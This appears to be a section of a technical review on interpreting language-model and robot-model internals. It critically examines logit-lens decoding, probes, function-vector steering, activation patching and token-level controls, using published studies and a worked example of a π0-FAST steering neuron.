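Decoding results also depend on how the decoder was trained. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, trained two probes on the same hidden states of Qwen3 models solving maths problems. Some failed attempts contained a step after which almost no continuation reached the right answer, while others stayed recoverable to the end. The researchers compared pairs containing one attempt of each kind. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on whether the final answer was correct scored the unrecoverable attempt higher in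 76% of pairs, while a probe trained partly on how often continuations succeeded did so in 40%. The two probes also differed in design, so training may not explain the whole difference.

To show that a model uses the information read from its vectors, a researcher has to change that information and check whether the output changes accordingly. A readable value can fail this test. Liang and Pan found positions where a value was readable but restoring it no longer helped the model.

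A word is a good name for a vector only if it fits both the texts in which the vector is active and the effects of changing the vector, across many contexts. Neither a decoder's accuracy nor the size of an effect tests this, because shuffling the vocabulary's strings among its tokens would leave both unchanged. For example, OpenVLA's action tokens can be decoded and clearly affect the robot, but their original strings don't describe anything it does.

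### Steering without a readable answer

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, the independent researcher Mohammed Suhail B Nadaf studied vectors that models use although the logit lens can't read them. These function vectors represent a task, such as naming a word's opposite, rather than a particular answer. To calculate one, Nadaf ran 15 inputs through a model twice, once after five solved examples and once alone, and took the difference between the average hidden states at the last position:

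f_ℓ = mean(h_ℓ with examples) − mean(h_ℓ without examples)

Nadaf then added a multiple of the vector to the hidden state of new prompts without examples:

h′_ℓ = h_ℓ + α f_ℓ

with α between 0.5 and 5. If the vector represents the task, the model should now name opposites without having seen any examples.

The 12 tasks included opposites, capital cities, Spanish translations, plurals, first letters and spelling words backwards, each with eight prompt wordings. The six models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, which gives 72 combinations of task and model. Steering counted as successful if its accuracy exceeded 10% at the best layer and multiplier. The logit lens counted as successful if the answer's first token was in the top ten more than 10% of the time at its best layer. (The sentiment task used a different measure.)

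| | Steering succeeded | Steering failed |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens succeeded | 58 | 3 |
| Logit lens failed | 10 | 1 |

Nadaf had expected many cases in which the lens could read the answer but steering failed. There were only three, compared with ten in which steering worked but the lens could not read the answer. With base Llama and capital cities, for example, steering at layer 4 reached 88% accuracy with the best of the eight wordings and averaged 66.5% across them, while the lens never exceeded 5.6%. One of the ten cases, steering base Llama to name categories such as *fruit* for *apple*, qualifies only because of its best wording. Its average was 8.5%, below the study's threshold.

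The function vectors' own top-token lists were even less informative. Vectors that steered with more than 90% accuracy had strings such as *deo*, *aber*, *aday* and *oman* among their top 50 tokens. Depending on the model, only 0.3% to 3.5% of the top 50 were correct answers to any question in the task. The same capitals vector is used for France and Japan, so it couldn't single out *Paris*, but its top tokens could still have been names of cities.

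But the vectors seem to represent the tasks. In base Llama, vectors for the past tense scored 89.2% on the wording they came from and 79.3% on other wordings. So an unreadable list is no reason to conclude that a vector has no function.

### Do the ten cases hold up?

Nadaf first tested whether mismatched coordinates explained the lens's failures, using a simplified tuned lens that rescales and shifts each coordinate separately. This test started from 14 unreadable cases instead of ten, probably because it scored the sentiment task differently. The tuned lens made only one of them readable, the first-letter task in the instruction-tuned Llama, where accuracy rose from 4.7% to 12.8%. But this lens can't mix coordinates, so it couldn't correct even the swapped coordinates in the earlier *coffee* example, and its failure in the other 13 cases doesn't rule out a mismatch.

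The next check used a two-layer probe, which can detect more complicated patterns. To pass, it had to reach 10% accuracy on unseen inputs and beat a probe trained on shuffled labels by at least five percentage points. It passed in five of the ten original cases. For first letters in the instruction-tuned Gemma, it scored 91.2%, compared with 34.6% for the shuffled-label probe and 8.1% for the logit lens.

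Subhnil and colleagues cite the remaining five of 72 cases as examples where steering worked but every decoder failed. This count matches the one in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, but most of these failures are weak evidence that the information is missing.

Three of the five concern object colours. There are only about eight colours, so a top-ten list can include nearly all of them. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, the shuffled control scored 98.5%, so even a perfect probe couldn't have beaten it by five points. The probe also failed this test in base Gemma, where the logit lens found the right colour 73% of the time.

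A fourth case, synonyms in the instruction-tuned Mistral, may reflect a problem that also affects unused tokens. The probe learns a separate output row for every token, so if an answer occurs only in the test examples, training never moves its row towards the vectors it should match. This could explain why the probe scored 0% on plurals in the instruction-tuned Gemma, although the logit lens found 90% of them. In the last case, first letters in base Llama, the probe scored 33.1% and the control 30.9%.

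Another weakness of the ten original cases is that the lens readings came from prompts without steering. Base Llama answered only 8% of those prompts about capitals correctly. Its best lens reading came from the last layer, where the logit lens gives the model's prediction. The lens therefore did not miss an answer that the model was about to write.

Nadaf also applied the lens to steered runs. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, the right colour was in the top ten 91.8% of the time, up from 1.2%. In base Llama, the right capital was there no more than 7.8% of the time. Nadaf suggests that Llama's function vectors work through channels the lens can't detect, such as changes in attention. But the steered model had five tokens to give the answer, while the lens covered only the next one, so the capital may have come later.

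The first-letter task, which accounts for three of the ten cases, may contain a labelling error. The lens tracked the token *A* without a space, but after a phrase such as "The first letter of apple is", a model would normally write a space and the letter as a single token, which has its own index and row. If the lens tracked the wrong entry, the probe could still succeed because the probe learned its own output rows. The scoring of the steered output was also lenient. It counted the letter as correct anywhere in up to three generated tokens, so a model that just repeated *apple* could have passed.

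### Patching and steering as tests

Activation patching at least copies a vector the model has produced itself. Nadaf used patching to find the layers where a function vector takes effect. On the past-tense and first-letter tasks, copying the hidden state at a single layer restored every answer in five of the six models. On the task of spelling words backwards, it restored no answers in any model where steering had worked well enough to test.

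Patching a whole hidden state from one run into another shows where the relevant information is, but not which word describes it. To test a word, a researcher has to change only the part of the state that the word is supposed to describe, as Gurnee and colleagues did when they replaced *spider* with *ant*. The two runs used for patching must also differ in little besides the information being tested, or the copied state may carry over some other difference.

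Steering tests a chosen direction, but success doesn't prove that the model normally uses that direction. Nadaf cites earlier work that found more than 800 nearly perpendicular vectors, each of which made a model write code. Steering can also work through dormant pathways, which play no part in the model's ordinary computation.

Adding a large vector to a hidden state can also change a model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to the vector's label. Suppose a hidden state has length 10 and a researcher adds a vector of length 50 at right angles to it. The sum has a length of about 51. Normalisation then scales the sum back to a standard size, which leaves the original contents about a fifth as strong as they would be without the added vector. Any other perpendicular vector of length 50 would weaken them just as much, whatever its top tokens.

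The comparison should therefore use random vectors of the same length as the real push:

r′ = r |αv| / |r|

The random vectors have to match the real vector's length within each model, because function vectors had an average length of about 280 in Gemma and 10 to 13 in Mistral. The researcher should also apply the random vectors at the same layer and position as the real one. If they searched several layers and multipliers for the best result, each random vector needs the same search. With 20 random vectors, a real vector that is no different from them has about a 5% chance of ranking first.

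Nadaf compared steering to ordinary prompting, with and without examples, but not to steering with random vectors. A random vector is very unlikely to make Llama name 88% of capitals, but it could do well on a lenient measure like the one for first letters. Häon and colleagues used random vectors in their robot experiments, but they don't report matching the lengths of these vectors to those of the steering vectors.

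### Controls for the tokens

Random pushes test whether a vector's effect is specific. Other controls test whether its top tokens deserve to be read as words.

| Control | Error it catches | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Flag under-trained tokens | Reading strings whose rows training hardly shaped | Unembedding matrix |
| Project random vectors | Finding a theme that many vectors would show | Unembedding matrix |
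| Remove the common direction | Mistaking a shift towards rare tokens for a concept | Unembedding matrix and the vector |
| Check both signs | Mistaking suppression for promotion | Both of these, plus activations on real inputs |
| Track the assigned label and the natural word together | Missing an answer that appears under another name | A running model |
| Compare the model before and after fine-tuning | Treating old words as evidence of current use | Weights of both models |

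Tracking both labels means following both *Q* and *A* when a prompt calls its first option *Q*, and both *foo* and *positive* when *foo* marks a good review.

### One robot vector, step by step

Vector 256528 is one of the six that Häon and colleagues used to steer π0-FAST towards "low". Its top tokens are *low*, *Low*, *fillType*, *low*, *Low*, *StoreMessageInfo*, *PerformLayout*, *LOW*, *lows* and *WithIOException*. The repeated words are probably separate tokens, one with a leading space and one without. If the numbering runs layer by layer, this is neuron 10,768 in layer 15, counting from 0.

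A reader can mark the four code names as suspicious from the list alone, but needs the unembedding matrix to confirm that they are under-trained by measuring their distance from known unused tokens. If they are under-trained, masking them leaves six forms of one word. These shouldn't count as separate pieces of evidence, because their rows are probably similar and their scores tend to rise together.

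As a rough comparison, at least six of the other 23 published steering lists also contain fragments or code names, such as *shenan*, *inappro* and *ArgumentParser*, so rare tokens may often fill the places left after the obvious words. But *fillType* ranks third in this list, ahead of several forms of *low*, so it isn't just filling a leftover place. A researcher with the model's weights could project random vectors and the other value vectors in layer 15 and count how often the same four names appear.

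Removing the common direction also requires the model's weights. If the code names then disappear and *low* remains, the names probably appeared because their tokens are rare. If the names stay, the vector may be related to code, where *LOW* is a plausible name for a setting. The researcher should estimate the direction from tokens that are still unused after robot training, because π0-FAST uses some formerly rare tokens as movement codes.

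The steering experiment fixed the neuron's activation at a positive value, so the top of the list was the relevant end. In normal use, this gated neuron might suppress *low* instead. Checking this requires the weights and recordings of the neuron's activation.

In exploratory tests on OpenVLA, Häon and colleagues fixed only the gate and let the other factor vary, which worked about as well. If that factor often changed sign, the push would often have been reversed, and a similar result despite this would count against the labels. Recording the signs would show whether this happened.

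No movement code appears among the vector's top ten tokens, so a researcher would also have to score those codes separately to find the vector's direct effect on movement. The training data allow a test that doesn't rely on tokens, because they include 25 episodes each of low, medium and high lifts, all with the same instruction. If the neuron represents height, its activation should differ between the low and high episodes.

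To compare the model with PaliGemma, the researcher can pair the old and new value vectors with the old and new unembedding rows, which gives four lists of tokens. If the old vector and old rows already produce *low* and the code names, the list is inherited from PaliGemma. If those tokens appear only with the new rows, they come from changes that robot training made to the unembedding rows rather than to the neuron's value vector.

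None of these steps shows that the neuron lowers the arm, because Häon and colleagues activated it only together with five others. Testing this would require steering with the neuron alone and comparing the effect with that of random vectors of equal length in layer 15. Researchers could also split the neuron's vector into the part along the common direction and the remainder, scale both to the same length, and steer with each. If only the part along the common direction lowers the arm, the word *low* doesn't explain the effect.

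### Methods that avoid unembedding rows

EmbedLens, from *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026), compares a vector with the rows of the input matrix instead of the unembedding rows, and ranks them by cosine similarity. It is meant to test whether the vector for part of an image already has a meaning when it enters the language model or gains one in the later layers. The method still relies on every input row being well trained. Cosine similarity also ignores length, so an unused row that weight decay has shrunk almost to zero can still rank highly.

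In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) instead compare vectors with hidden states from real sentences. They ran about 3 million image captions through each language model and stored every token's hidden states at eight layers. For a new vector, they find the stored states with the highest cosine similarity and return the words and captions those states came from. For example, the vector for part of a building matched *stories* in a caption about a building "with many stories". Seeing the whole sentence makes a fragment with several uses easier to interpret.

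LatentLens was tested on 15 vision-language models. GPT-5 judged whether any of the top five words for an image patch fitted the patch or the rest of the image. On average, 68% of patches passed with LatentLens, compared with 32% for the input matrix and 24% for the logit lens. GPT-5 agreed substantially with human judges on 1,020 examples. But LatentLens takes its words from captions, which mostly contain words for visible things, whereas the logit lens draws on the whole vocabulary, so part of the advantage may come from the choice of text. Giving each image the words retrieved for another would show how many matches occur by chance.

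LatentLens lists only tokens that occur in its captions, so unused tokens can't appear. The method assumes that similar hidden states have similar meanings, even in different layers, and that the stored hidden states cover the relevant concept. Captions would be a poor source for a robot's movements, but researchers could store hidden states from recorded demonstrations and label them with what the arm did next. Value vectors are harder to read this way because each is only a small part of what a layer adds to a hidden state.

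Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) inserts a hidden state into a different prompt and lets the model continue, for example by describing the inserted item. This can produce a phrase rather than a single token. The method assumes that the model interprets the vector the same way in its new position, and the prompt can influence the description. The answer still passes through the unembedding matrix. A robot model that outputs only movement codes couldn't give a description in words, so a researcher would have to insert its vector into the original vision-language model and assume that robot training had not changed the vector's meaning.
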